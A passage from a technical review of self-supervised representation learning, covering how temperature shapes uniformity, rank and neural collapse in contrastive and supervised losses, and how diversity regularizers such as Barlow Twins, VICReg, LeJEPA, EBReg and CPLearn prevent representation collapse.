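where $s_{\max}$ is the similarity to the nearest negative. This loss ignores all other negatives, and it is 0 as soon as the partner is closer than any of them. Models that Wang and Liu trained on it learned nothing useful. As τ grows without limit, the loss instead approaches a sum in which every negative gets the same push. With that loss, a linear probe on CIFAR-10 reached 74.8%, compared with 83.3% for the ordinary loss at τ = 0.3. But when they kept the equal push and used only the 4,095 nearest stored outputs as negatives, accuracy rose to 84.8%. The training thus has to concentrate on similar negatives, and a low temperature is one way to achieve this.

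### Uniformity and tolerance

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, introduced a measure of how evenly a model's outputs cover the sphere. With the sign that Wang and Liu use in their results, uniformity is

$$U = -\ln \mathbb{E}\,\exp\!\left(-t\,\|z-z'\|^2\right),$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the outputs for two random images. At the usual setting $t = 2$, $U$ is 0 if all outputs coincide and close to 4 if they cover a sphere of many dimensions evenly. Wang and Liu also measured tolerance, the average cosine similarity between images of the same class. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 at several temperatures, taking the negatives from a store of past outputs.

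| Temperature τ | Uniformity | Tolerance | Linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 3.86 | 0.10 | 51.8% |
| 0.3 | 3.60 | 0.27 | 56.4% |
| 0.7 | 3.18 | 0.33 | 51.0% |
| 1.0 | 2.96 | 0.34 | 48.3% |
| equal push on all negatives | 2.12 | 0.39 | 39.3% |

Lowering the temperature spread the outputs more evenly but also pushed images of the same class apart, and accuracy was highest at intermediate temperatures. The supplement to the conference version, *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2021), gives results for twelve temperatures. The pattern is similar on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where accuracy was 63.9% at τ = 0.05, 75.4% at 0.2 and 65.5% at 1.0.

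Wang and Liu call this the uniformity-tolerance dilemma. The loss treats every other photograph as a negative, even if it shows the same kind of object, and a low temperature makes the loss push hardest against photographs of the same kind of object. Tolerance is highest under complete collapse, so high tolerance is not a goal in itself.

Wang and Liu also separated the two effects of a high temperature by keeping the softmax but dropping all except the most similar negatives from the loss. Uniformity on CIFAR-100 then stayed between 3.86 and 3.88 at every temperature in the comparison, and accuracy at τ = 1.0 rose from 48.3% to 56.8%. The ordinary loss therefore does badly at high temperatures largely because it pushes too weakly against similar negatives. A high temperature also helped by bringing the two views of each photograph closer together.

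To avoid choosing one compromise for the whole of training, *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) proposes a temperature that adapts to the state of the model. *Does a Shared Temperature Imply a Shared Angular Scale* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single τ can also produce different degrees of sharpness for different classes in ProCo, a supervised contrastive method that compares each image with a distribution fitted to each class. In high dimensions, the score for class $c$ rises with cosine similarity at a rate of about $A_c/\tau$, where $A_c$ is the length of the average of the class's unit-length outputs. If a class is scattered enough for $A_c$ to be 0.5, a temperature of 0.1 acts like 0.2. Adjusting the scores to equalise these rates raised linear-probe accuracy on the encoder by 0.2 to 0.9 points in seven settings with unevenly sized classes.

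### Even coverage and rank

Uniformity measures how spread out the outputs are, using the distances between them, and it barely changes when the outputs occupy fewer dimensions. Outputs that cover a sphere evenly in $d$ dimensions have a uniformity of about $4 - 8/d$, which is 3.94 for 128 dimensions and 3.88 for 64. A model could lose half of its dimensions and still have a higher uniformity than Wang and Liu's model at τ = 0.07, so their results do not rule out dimensional collapse at low temperatures.

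Chaudhry (2026), in *Asymptotic and Finite-Time Guarantees for Langevin-Based Temperature Annealing in InfoNCE*, the usual name for the contrastive softmax loss, cites dimensional collapse at low temperatures as one reason to vary τ during training. *Breaking the Geometric Bottleneck* (2026) measured effective rank directly for a supervised contrastive loss that treats images of the same class as positive pairs. In its distillation experiments with DINOv2 and CIFAR-100, effective rank and probe accuracy both rose with temperature.

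| Temperature τ | Effective rank | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16.2 | 24.0% |
| 0.1 | 20.0 | 25.8% |
| 0.2 | 22.5 | 27.2% |
| 0.5 | 23.2 | 29.2% |
| 0.7 | 26.2 | 31.7% |

The paper's explanation is that a low temperature packs each class so tightly that the 100 classes occupy too few dimensions. This depends on the labels. In Wang and Liu's experiments, which used no labels, a low temperature pushed members of a class apart. The two results are compatible, but the accuracies in this experiment are low, and it was the only part of the study in which rank and accuracy improved together.

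Some tests of quality also miss the effect of temperature. *Learning by Shifting* (2026) trained contrastive models on time series and found that linear-probe accuracy varied by less than 0.5 points between τ = 0.1 and τ = 1.0. Nearest-neighbour classification was more sensitive to temperature and did better at higher values. The paper's explanation is that low temperatures form tight clusters, which a linear classifier can separate, but distort the neighbourhoods around individual points.

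### Learned temperatures that fall to zero

Some contrastive methods train the temperature along with the encoders. The best-known is CLIP, OpenAI's method for matching images with their captions. It uses an image encoder and a text encoder, and applies the softmax both over captions for each image and over images for each caption.

Gui, Ma and Ma (2025), in *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables*, found that the temperature then tends towards zero. The loss for one image can be written as

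$$\ln\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq i}\exp\big((s_{ij}-s_{ii})/\tau\big)\Big).$$

If the right caption is more similar to the image than any other caption, every exponent is negative, so lowering τ always lowers the loss. τ therefore falls because the matching succeeds.

Gui and colleagues also studied intrinsic dimension, the number of independent quantities needed to specify a point among the representations. A curved line has intrinsic dimension 1 even if it winds through twenty directions, so representations can have full rank and a low intrinsic dimension. Their theorem assumes that two encoders exist that give both members of every pair identical outputs, up to scale, while keeping all the information the members share. The encoders that minimise the loss then have the same intrinsic dimension as the shared information, because a lower one would lose some of that information and a higher one would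 include details present in only one member of the pair, which would prevent the outputs from matching.

The formal definition is weaker than this description because it allows any measurable re-encoding of the outputs, including one that combines two real numbers into one by interleaving their digits. Taken literally, the definition would give every non-constant encoder a dimension of 1. The theorem needs an additional smoothness condition to support the intended claim, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

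In one experiment, the two members of each pair were lists of 20 random numbers with five numbers in common. As Gui and colleagues raised the output size from 1, the estimated intrinsic dimension levelled off near 5, and the accuracy of matching the pairs levelled off too. An earlier example with two shared numbers and three outputs is less informative. The learned outputs had nearly equal lengths, so they lay close to the surface of a sphere, which is two-dimensional. The encoders would therefore have reached a dimension of 2 just by covering the sphere.

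Another experiment used measurements of RNA and proteins from the same bone marrow cells. The estimated dimension stayed at or below 10 for output sizes up to 29, and cell-type classification stopped improving beyond about 10 outputs. The temperature converged towards zero on this dataset and on two image-text datasets. The encoders kept what the pairs had in common, so the unused output dimensions are not a harmful collapse.

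The result depends on encoders that can match the pairs. When Gui and colleagues replaced the five-layer networks with two-layer ones that could not match them, training made the outputs for the two kinds of data perpendicular to each other. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) attributes a related problem, the separation of image and text representations into different regions, to the limit of low temperature. In that limit, the loss requires only that each image be closer to its own caption than to any other caption, which is possible even when images and captions are far apart.

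These findings do not conflict with Wang and Liu's failed runs at the zero-temperature limit. Their models had to train on the limiting loss from the start, whereas a learned temperature falls as the matching improves.

### High temperatures in supervised classifiers

A supervised classifier with $C$ classes gives each image $C$ scores, called logits, and a softmax turns them into class probabilities. When the classifier is trained until it makes no errors, its representations often undergo neural collapse, in which the representations of each class shrink to a single point. If the classes are the same size, these points end up equally far apart. The network still separates the classes perfectly. The $C$ points add up to zero when measured from their average, so they span $C-1$ directions, and the logits also have rank $C-1$.

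Masarczyk and colleagues found that classifiers trained at a high temperature can end up far below this rank, a tendency they call rank-deficit bias. To measure the rank, they arranged the logits for all images in a matrix and counted the singular values above a small cut-off. They also trained linear probes on every layer, using images from a different dataset. The last two columns show how far accuracy on that dataset fell between the best layer and the final one.

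| Network and dataset | Logit rank, τ = 1 | Logit rank, high τ | Accuracy lost by the final layer, τ = 1 | Accuracy lost by the final layer, high τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 9 | 9 | 29% | 54% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 99 | 72 | 16% | 51% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-100 | 99 | 27 | 5% | 50% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k | 947 | 128 | 5% | 22% |

The temperatures are much higher than those used in self-supervised learning. The ImageNet-1k result comes from τ = 1,000, and those runs also had a different learning rate and number of epochs. On CIFAR-100, where only the temperature changed, the rank of a ResNet-18 remained 99 at τ = 10 but fell to 94 at τ = 100 and 57 at τ = 200.

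The explanation of Masarczyk and colleagues has four steps.

1. **The outputs start out nearly uniform.** At τ = 100, the logits 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330. Every image then has almost the same loss, $\ln C$.
2. **The logits have to grow.** The temperature is fixed, so the network can sharpen its outputs only by enlarging the logits. With 100 classes, a probability of 0.9 for the right class requires a lead of about 6.8 over the others at τ = 1 and about 680 at τ = 100.
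3. **A few directions grow fastest.** The logit matrix is a product $M = WA$ of the last layer's weights and the representations that enter it. The product is largest when the leading singular vectors of $W$ line up with those of $A$. If this happens in every layer, the leading singular values multiply. Eight layers that each double their leading direction enlarge it 256-fold, while directions that do not line up grow much less.
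4. **The gradients lose rank.** The gradient for a layer's weights is a product that includes the layer's input, so its rank cannot exceed the rank of that input. Once the representations occupy few directions, the next layer's weights can change in only a few directions, which makes the loss of rank hard to reverse.

In an eight-hidden-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 at high temperature, only the leading singular vectors aligned at first, and their singular value dominated. Two more directions began to grow around epoch 8. The same network at τ = 1 showed almost no alignment. The cut-off for counting a direction toward the rank is usually proportional to the largest singular value, so a direction can drop out of the count without shrinking if the leading one grows.

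Small initial logits act like a high temperature. When Masarczyk and colleagues varied the size of the starting weights instead of the temperature, smaller initial logits led to a lower final rank. When they chose temperatures that compensated for the differences in logit size, the networks reached nearly the same rank. VGG-19, an image network whose initial logits are much smaller than a ResNet's, had a rank of only 74 on CIFAR-100 at τ = 1. Lowering the temperature cannot always prevent a low rank when the starting weights are very small, because in a deep network such weights reduce the rank of the representations before training begins. Layer normalization prevented the loss of rank even with small initial logits.

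### Rank before and after the softmax

Logits can have low rank while the softmax outputs have full rank. For example, suppose four classes have directions at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° on a circle, and the score between two classes is the cosine of the angle between them. The scores for the first class are 1, 0, −1 and 0, and the full score matrix has rank 2. At τ = 0.1, the softmax puts more than 0.9999 of each row on its own class, and the output matrix has rank 4. Masarczyk and colleagues proved that rank-2 logits can give full-rank outputs for any number of classes if the scores are large enough relative to the temperature, though the logits of trained networks have much higher rank.

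Their Proposition 3.1 relates the singular values of the outputs to how much the outputs overlap. Let $S$ be an $n\times n$ matrix whose columns $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are softmax outputs, with largest singular value $\sigma_1$ and smallest $\sigma_n$. Then

$$0\le\sigma_1-\sigma_n \le \sqrt{1+r}-\sqrt{\max\{1/n-r,\;0\}},\qquad r=\max_i\sum_{j\neq i}\langle s_i,s_j\rangle.$$

The proof uses the matrix $S^{\top}S$, whose diagonal entries lie between $1/n$ and 1. By Gershgorin's theorem, each eigenvalue of this matrix lies within $r$ of some diagonal entry. The singular values of $S$ are the square roots of these eigenvalues.

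| Four outputs | $r$ | Bound on the gap | Actual gap | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four different one-hot vectors | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| The same one-hot vector four times | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Four uniform vectors | 0.75 | 1.32 | 1 | 1 |

Larger logits reduce the overlap $r$ between outputs that peak at different classes, which lets the rank rise. The bound guarantees full rank only if $r$ is below $1/n$, and this condition fails as soon as two outputs peak at the same class. Too low a temperature can also reduce the rank. For a $5\times5$ matrix of scores with rank 1, Masarczyk and colleagues found the highest output rank at an intermediate temperature. Below it, outputs with the same leading coordinate became nearly identical, and SEM's bound relies on this effect.

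The drop in logit rank is compatible with the one-hot outputs that low temperatures produce, because a network trained at a high temperature enlarges its logits until they are large relative to the temperature. Its softmax outputs can then be sharp and varied even though the logits occupy few directions. In a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, the rank of the outputs rose quickly as the logits grew, while the rank of the logits stayed low.

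### Effects on unfamiliar data

Masarczyk and colleagues connect the low rank to the final layers' poorer performance on unfamiliar data, but their results show that logit rank does not fully explain this. On CIFAR-10, the rank was 9 at every temperature, but in a separate sweep the accuracy lost by the final layer of a ResNet-18 rose from 8% at τ = 1 to 52% at τ = 1,000. On CIFAR-100, the same network's accuracy loss rose from 10% to 30% between τ = 1 and τ = 10, before the rank had changed. In VGG-19, the rank fell from 74 to 45 while the accuracy loss stayed near 69%. The logit rank cannot exceed the number of classes, so it gives little information about how much variety the earlier layers have kept.

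The final layers of these networks also contributed less to accuracy. In a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1k, a probe on a layer 78% of the way through the network came within 1% of the final accuracy, whereas at τ = 1 the whole network was needed.

High temperatures helped with a different task, recognising images from an unfamiliar dataset. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and shown images from CIFAR-10, the chance of ranking an unfamiliar image as more unusual than a familiar one rose from 63.7% to 77.0%. A classifier that keeps only the differences between its own classes is less useful for a new task, but it may make unfamiliar images easier to detect.

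### Matrix entropy and the shape of neural collapse

Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Information-Theoretic Metrics Associated with Neural Collapse in Supervised Training*, found a similar effect in the representations that enter the classifier. They scaled $N$ representations to length 1, computed the $N\times N$ matrix of their similarities, and took its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The matrix entropy is

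$$H = -\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{N}\ln\frac{\lambda_i}{N},$$

and $e^H$ is an effective rank. This is a different quantity from the entropy of a softmax output, which rises with the temperature when the scores stay the same.

As Song and colleagues raised the training temperature, the matrix entropy fell markedly while accuracy hardly changed. Two standard clustering measures improved because classes became tighter relative to the distances between them. The entropy can fall because each class has shrunk to a point, which does not harm classification on the same classes. Under neural collapse, the entropy would be $\ln(C-1)$, or 4.6 for CIFAR-100. Two classes at opposite points have an entropy of 0, although Song and colleagues interpret that value as a sign that all representations are identical. When the entropy is low, a second measurement, such as accuracy, is needed to distinguish tight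 classes from merged ones.

Temperature can also change the arrangement of the classes without changing the number of directions. Neural collapse in its usual form needs at least $C-1$ dimensions for $C$ classes. In *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026) analysed the case of $d$ dimensions and between $d+2$ and $2d$ classes, with class vectors and representations of length 1 that can move freely. In the limit of zero temperature, many arrangements are equally good. At positive temperatures their losses differ, and the arrangement with the lowest loss changes with τ.

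The smallest case in which the best arrangement changes with temperature has six classes in four dimensions. Below a certain temperature, the best arrangement puts four classes at the corners of a tetrahedron and the other two at opposite ends of a line perpendicular to it. Above a higher threshold, the best arrangement is two triangles in perpendicular planes. Both arrangements use all four dimensions. The comparison covers only arrangements that are optimal at zero temperature, so it does not establish which arrangement is best overall at a given τ.

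### Why the direction of the effect differs

The studies that varied the temperature, or let training choose it, measured different quantities.

| Study | Softmax runs over | Quantity | Effect of a higher temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Liu | views in the batch or store | uniformity, from distances between outputs | falls |
| *Breaking the Geometric Bottleneck* | samples, with class labels | effective rank of representations | rises |
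| Gui and colleagues | paired samples of two kinds | intrinsic dimension | no comparison, because training sets τ |
| Masarczyk and colleagues | classes | rank of the logits | falls |
| Song and colleagues | classes | matrix entropy of representations | falls |

The opposite effects on rank probably also arise because a supervised classifier can increase its logits without limit, while a contrastive loss usually compares outputs of length 1, whose similarities cannot exceed 1. The mechanism that Masarczyk and colleagues describe begins with the growth of the logits. In a contrastive loss, if a view's partner is identical to it and its 8,190 negatives are all perpendicular to it, the partner gets a probability of 0.73 at τ = 0.1 and 0.0003 at τ = 1, and further training cannot raise the partner's score. Masarczyk and colleagues studied only supervised image classification and suggest self-supervised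 losses as a topic for later work, so their result does not predict that a high temperature lowers the rank in SimCLR.

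## Experiments that add a diversity term to the loss

BYOL, SimSiam and DINO depend on training details, such as a predictor or a slow teacher, to keep their outputs varied, while contrastive methods compare each image with many others. A loss can instead include a term that rewards variety, measured by statistics of the whole batch. If collapse is a drop in variance and rank, this term should prevent it even when the two branches are identical and have no predictor, stop-gradient or slow teacher. Most of the methods used to test this idea have no softmax, so only a few of the experiments involve temperature.

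### Barlow Twins and VICReg

Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, measured the correlation $C_{ij}$, across a batch, between coordinate $i$ of the output for one view and coordinate $j$ of the output for the other. Their loss pushes the matrix of correlations towards the identity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i (1-C_{ii})^2 + \lambda\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}C_{ij}^2,\qquad \lambda = 0.005.$$

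The first sum rewards agreement between views and also blocks complete collapse, because a coordinate with the same value for every image cannot correlate with anything. The first sum can still be zero if all coordinates are copies of one another. The second sum penalises such copies, which works against dimensional collapse.

With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for 300 epochs, the full loss gave a linear-probe accuracy of 71.4%. The first sum alone gave 57.3%, and the second alone gave 0.1%, which is chance. Without the first sum, nothing makes the outputs for two views of a photograph match, so the outputs can be uncorrelated without carrying any information about the photograph.

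Dividing by the standard deviation, as a correlation does, hides the scale of the outputs. They can shrink until rounding errors matter, so Barlow Twins adds a small constant to the denominator. Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, replaced the division with an explicit penalty on low variance. For a batch $Z$ of outputs with $d$ coordinates, the two diversity terms are

$$v(Z)=\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}\max\!\left(0,\;1-\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z^j)+\epsilon}\right),\qquad c(Z)=\frac1d\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{Cov}(Z)_{ij}^2.$$

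The full loss is 25 times the squared distance between the two views, plus $25v$ and $c$ for each branch.

In the example of four photographs from the start of this report, the variance term penalizes only complete collapse and the covariance term penalizes only dimensional collapse. In the complete collapse, where every photograph has the representation (3, 1), the variance term is 0.99 and the covariance term is 0. In the dimensional collapse, where the representations lie on a line from (−2, −2) to (2, 2), the variance term is 0 and the covariance term is about 11.

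The square root in $v$ makes the penalty act on the standard deviation, whose gradient does not fade to zero as the outputs approach their average. The gradient of the variance does, so a penalty on the variance itself would stop pushing the outputs apart just as they collapse.

Bardes and colleagues varied the weights of the three terms, again with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, for 100 epochs.

| Accuracy | Weight of view distance | Weight of variance | Weight of covariance |
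|---|---|---|---|
| 68.6% | 25 | 25 | 1 |
| 68.1% | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 57.5% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| collapse | 25 | 0 | 1 |
| collapse | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| collapse | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| collapse | 1 | 10 | 1 |

The variance term alone avoids complete collapse, and the covariance term adds 11 points. But training can still fail with both terms. One likely reason is that shrinking all the outputs also lowers the covariance term. With all weights equal to 1, the loss at complete collapse is only about 2, which may be less than the covariance penalty on varied outputs. This explanation does not cover the failure with weights of 1, 10 and 1, and Bardes and colleagues report only that training was unstable when the first two weights were very different.

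With well-chosen loss weights, VICReg avoided collapse and reached 67.4% accuracy without a predictor, a stop-gradient, a moving average or batch normalization in the projector. The same network collapsed when the variance and covariance terms were removed. SimSiam also collapsed without its predictor and the batch normalization in its projector. Its accuracy rose to 56.8% with the variance term added and to 66.1% with both terms.

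The terms did little for methods that already worked. The variance term raised SimSiam's accuracy from 67.9% to 68.1% and BYOL's from 69.3% to 70.2%, and BYOL's gain fell to 0.2 points after 1,000 epochs. Small gains for BYOL are expected under implicit variance regularization, since its updates already restore variance. Combining a diversity term with a predictor or stop-gradient can also reduce accuracy. Barlow Twins fell from 71.4% to 70.2% with a predictor, 70.5% with a stop-gradient, and 61.3% with both.

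Zbontar and colleagues also tried a softmax-style loss over the entries of the correlation matrix, with a temperature. They report only one result for it, 63.3%, which does not show what effect the temperature has.

### LeJEPA and the isotropic Gaussian

Variance and covariance do not fully describe a distribution. Suppose the first coordinate $x$ follows a standard normal distribution and the second is $x$ or $-x$ with equal probability. Both coordinates have variance 1 and their covariance is 0, so VICReg's diversity terms are at their minimum, yet every point lies on one of two crossing lines.

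Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, instead specified the whole distribution of the representations. They chose the isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with the same variance in every direction and no correlation between directions. They justified this choice by analysing the errors of classifiers later trained on the representations. The variance of a least-squares linear probe's weights is proportional to the sum of $1/s_k$, where $s_k$ is the variance of the representations along direction $k$. This sum is 2.67 for two directions with variances 1.5 and 0.5, and 2 if both have variance 1. They also proved that, among distributions with the same total variance, the isotropic Gaussian minimises a measure of the bias of nearest-neighbour classifiers. These results concern the worst case over all possible tasks.

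A direct comparison of high-dimensional distributions would be expensive. LeJEPA uses the fact that a distribution is an isotropic Gaussian exactly when its projection onto every line is a standard normal distribution. At each training step, its regularizer, called SIGReg, draws about a thousand random directions $a$ and projects the $N$ outputs $z_n$ in the batch onto each. It then applies the Epps–Pulley test,

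$$T(a)=N\int\left|\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}e^{\,it\,a^{\top}z_n}-e^{-t^2/2}\right|^2 w(t)\,dt,$$

and averages the results. The sum inside is the characteristic function of the projected outputs, which determines their distribution, and $e^{-t^2/2}$ is that of a standard normal. The weight $w(t)$ is also $e^{-t^2/2}$. For a batch of 256 true Gaussian samples, $T$ averages about 1.1. If all 256 outputs are zero, it is about 105. For the crossing lines, $T$ is large along the lines themselves, because half of the points project to zero there.

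The LeJEPA loss is $(1-\lambda)$ times the squared distance between views plus $\lambda$ times SIGReg, with a recommended $\lambda$ of 0.05. LeJEPA has no predictor, stop-gradient or teacher. VICReg is close to a special case of LeJEPA in which SIGReg compares only the mean and standard deviation of each projection.

LeJEPA reached 79% on ImageNet with a ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it reached between 91.5% and 95% with about 50 architectures from eight families. The rank correlation between its training loss and linear-probe accuracy was about 85%, and nearly 99% after a correction for $\lambda$. BYOL's loss, by contrast, is lowest when the encoder has collapsed.

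### Collapsed batches that pass LeJEPA's test

Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, challenged both the test and its target. They made batches of 256 outputs with 64 coordinates, confined each batch to a subspace of 48 dimensions, and moved the points within it to minimise SIGReg. Every batch passed the test for an isotropic Gaussian, as did 90% of batches confined to 32 dimensions.

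Sampling noise explains this. If the outputs fill only $r$ of $d$ dimensions but keep the right total variance, the variance along a random direction is still 1 on average. It differs between directions by an amount whose own variance is

$$\frac{2(d-r)}{r(d+2)},$$

or about 0.010 for $r=48$ and $d=64$. The variance estimated from 256 true Gaussian samples fluctuates by a similar amount, $2/256\approx0.008$. Testing more directions does not reduce this noise, but a larger batch does, and with 1,024 outputs the test rejected the 48-dimensional batches.

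Das and Chaudhari designed these batches to fool the test, but they also found partial collapse in trained LeJEPA encoders. Their participation ratio, a measure of effective rank that equals $d$ only when all directions have the same variance, stayed far below $d$ throughout training. SIGReg therefore guards against complete collapse much better than against dimensional collapse.

They also argue that an isotropic Gaussian is the wrong target, because it makes an output's length independent of its direction. The view-matching part of the loss favours shorter outputs for images whose views disagree, typically ambiguous images that lie between classes, so length comes to depend on direction. The two parts of the loss therefore conflict, so the choice of the weight $\lambda$ matters. On ImageNet-100, changing $\lambda$ moved LeJEPA's accuracy by up to 7.7 points, which qualifies Balestriero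 and LeCun's description of the method as stable.

Their replacement, PolarReg, compares the lengths of the outputs and the angles between them with those of an isotropic Gaussian, but lets length depend on direction. On ImageNet-100, accuracy was 78.9% with SIGReg, 80.0% with separate penalties on lengths, angles and their dependence, and 81.0% without the penalty on dependence. Both the stricter check on angles and letting length depend on direction thus helped. On ImageNet, PolarReg matched the final accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants in 4.7 times fewer epochs and ended 1.8 points higher.

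### EBReg and maximum entropy

EBReg does not prescribe a distribution. Kappiyath, Sreelatha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Collapse Prevention with Score-Based Entropy Maximization*, start from the mutual information between the outputs $h$ and $h'$ for two views. This equals the entropy of $h$ minus the entropy that remains once $h'$ is known. Two steps make it usable:

1. They add Gaussian noise of size σ to $h$. This can only lower the mutual information, and it gives the outputs a well-defined entropy even if they lie in a subspace.
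2. They replace the unknown distribution of the noisy $h$ given $h'$ with a Gaussian of width $\omega$ centred on $h'$. This also can only lower the estimate, and it turns the second entropy into a squared distance.

The result, for outputs with $d$ coordinates, is

$$I(h;h') \;\ge\; H(h+\sigma\varepsilon)\;-\;\frac{d}{2\omega^2}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}\;-\;\text{constant},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is the squared distance between views divided by $d$. Raising the bound means matching the views while keeping the entropy of all outputs high. Scaling up the outputs would also raise the entropy, so EBReg normalises them.

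Computing the entropy requires the density of the outputs, which is unknown, but computing its gradient requires only the score, which is the gradient of the log-density. EBReg trains a small second network to predict the noise added to each output, and estimates the score as the negative of this prediction divided by σ. The encoder then moves outputs against the score, towards less crowded regions. EBReg applies a stop-gradient to the score but not to either branch's output.

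This push vanishes on average along a direction with exactly zero variance, so exact collapse remains a fixed point. Kappiyath and colleagues prove that if the distribution along a direction is Gaussian and the score is exact, any small variance grows by a roughly constant fraction at each step. In the linear theory of BYOL, that fraction gets smaller as the variance does, so recovery is slower.

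On ImageNet, EBReg reached 75.57% accuracy with ViT-L, compared with 75.32% for SIGReg in the same setup. With a ResNet-50, EBReg reached 67.92%, compared with 68.02% for VICReg and 66.42% for SIGReg, and training collapsed without the entropy term. EBReg had the highest effective rank in both groups. The accuracies are too close to show that EBReg is the better method.

The entropy view explains why different methods aim at different distributions. The outputs with the highest entropy depend on what the network allows.

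| Constraint on the outputs | Highest-entropy distribution | Related methods |
|---|---|---|
| mean of zero and fixed total variance | isotropic Gaussian | LeJEPA; VICReg for the covariance |
| fixed length | uniform over the sphere | contrastive methods |
| one of $K$ one-hot codes | every code equally often | SwAV |

For one-hot codes, the entropy is $-\sum_k w_k\ln w_k$, where $w_k$ is the share of inputs that receive code $k$. With four codes, it is 1.39 when all shares are equal, 0.94 when the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and 0 in one-hot collapse. Balanced assignment enforces equal shares directly.

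This target applies only to outputs that are already one-hot. Kappiyath and colleagues derive it in theory, but their ImageNet experiments use continuous outputs.

### A design meant to exclude four kinds of collapse

*Collapse-Proof Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Sansone, Lebailly and Tuytelaars, 2024) combined discrete codes with a diversity term. Its method, CPLearn, aims to prevent complete collapse, dimensional collapse, cluster collapse (some codes go unused) and intracluster collapse (images that share a code get nearly identical representations).

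CPLearn compares each output, which has $f$ coordinates, with $c$ fixed random codes made of +1s and −1s, and applies a softmax over the codes. For a batch of $n$ images with probabilities $p_{ij}$ and $p'_{ij}$ for the two views, the loss is

$$-\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{c}p_{ij}\ln p'_{ij}\;-\;\frac1c\sum_{j=1}^{c}\ln\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_{ij}\Big).$$

The first part of the loss is a cross-entropy, as in DINO. Gradients flow through both views, so training can lower the entropy of the outputs as well as the disagreement between them. The second part rewards equal use of the codes. The proof shows that when the loss is at its minimum, every output is almost one-hot and every code receives the same number of images, which rules out complete collapse and cluster collapse. Because the codes are frozen, they cannot merge as DINO's prototypes do. If they are also perpendicular,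 equal use spreads the outputs over all directions. Having many codes leaves few images per code, which limits intracluster collapse.

The softmax temperature is not tuned but follows from the sizes involved:

$$\tau=\frac{f}{\sqrt n\,\ln\!\big((1-\epsilon(c-1))/\epsilon\big)},\qquad \epsilon=10^{-8}.$$

At this temperature, an output aligned with one code and perpendicular to the rest gives that code a probability of $1-\epsilon(c-1)$, or 0.9998 for 16,384 codes. The temperature makes the one-hot solution reachable, and the second part of the loss spreads the images over the codes.

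The proof of this guarantee assumes that the encoder can produce any output and that the codes are exactly perpendicular, which is possible for at most $f$ codes. With more codes than that, random codes are perpendicular only on average. The largest experiment used 131,072 codes, far more than the number of images in a batch, so exactly equal use of the codes was impossible.

The experiments nevertheless support freezing the codes. With a small vision transformer on ImageNet-100, CPLearn's linear-probe accuracy rose from 70.8% with 128 codes to 78.0% with 131,072. With the same loss and an ordinary trainable projector, accuracy stayed between 71.8% and 73.2% for every number of codes tested. CPLearn's clusters also matched the true classes better than those of the other methods, scoring 70.9 on a standard 0–100 scale of agreement, compared with 64.7 for DINO.

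### Costs and comparisons with self-distillation

Barlow Twins and VICReg need very wide outputs. VICReg's accuracy after 100 epochs was 55.9% with 256 coordinates and 68.6% with 8,192. The covariance matrix for 8,192 coordinates has 67 million entries. In the ImageNet-100 experiments of Sansone and colleagues, Barlow Twins ran out of memory at 32,768 coordinates. The compute and memory that SIGReg uses grow only linearly with the batch size and the number of coordinates.

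Methods with a diversity term otherwise take about as much time and memory as self-distillation. On 32 GPUs, 100 epochs took 10 hours and 14.6 GB per GPU for BYOL, and 11 hours and 11.3 GB for VICReg, which has no teacher to store. EBReg's second network made each epoch 13.6% slower than with SIGReg. EBReg is also sensitive to its settings. Raising the noise size from 4.5 to 5.0 lowered ResNet-50 accuracy by 2.5 points, and reducing it to 4.25 lowered accuracy by 5.6 points.

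The closest comparisons with self-distillation, in which a student learns to match a teacher, use the same encoder and dataset for both methods.

| Encoder and dataset | Self-distillation | Diversity term |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 100 epochs | BYOL 69.3% | VICReg 68.6%, Barlow Twins 68.7% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, full training | BYOL 74.1% | Barlow Twins 73.2% |
| ResNet-200 of double width, ImageNet | BYOL 79.6% | VICReg 77.3% |
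| Small vision transformer, ImageNet-100 | DINO 76.2% | Barlow Twins 77.2%, CPLearn 78.0% |

BYOL still leads by about one point with a ResNet-50 and by more with the ResNet-200. Giving BYOL the same wide projector as Barlow Twins lowered its accuracy to 72.3%, so each method does best with its own projector. Methods with diversity terms do better on ImageNet-100, but each figure is the best of several output sizes, and the dataset is much smaller than ImageNet.

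There is less evidence for larger vision transformers. LeJEPA's 79% is close to the 79.03% that Kappiyath and colleagues report for I-JEPA with a ViT-H, although the two training recipes differ. Balestriero and LeCun also found that a moving-average teacher slightly improves the performance of vision transformers, even though LeJEPA avoids collapse without one.

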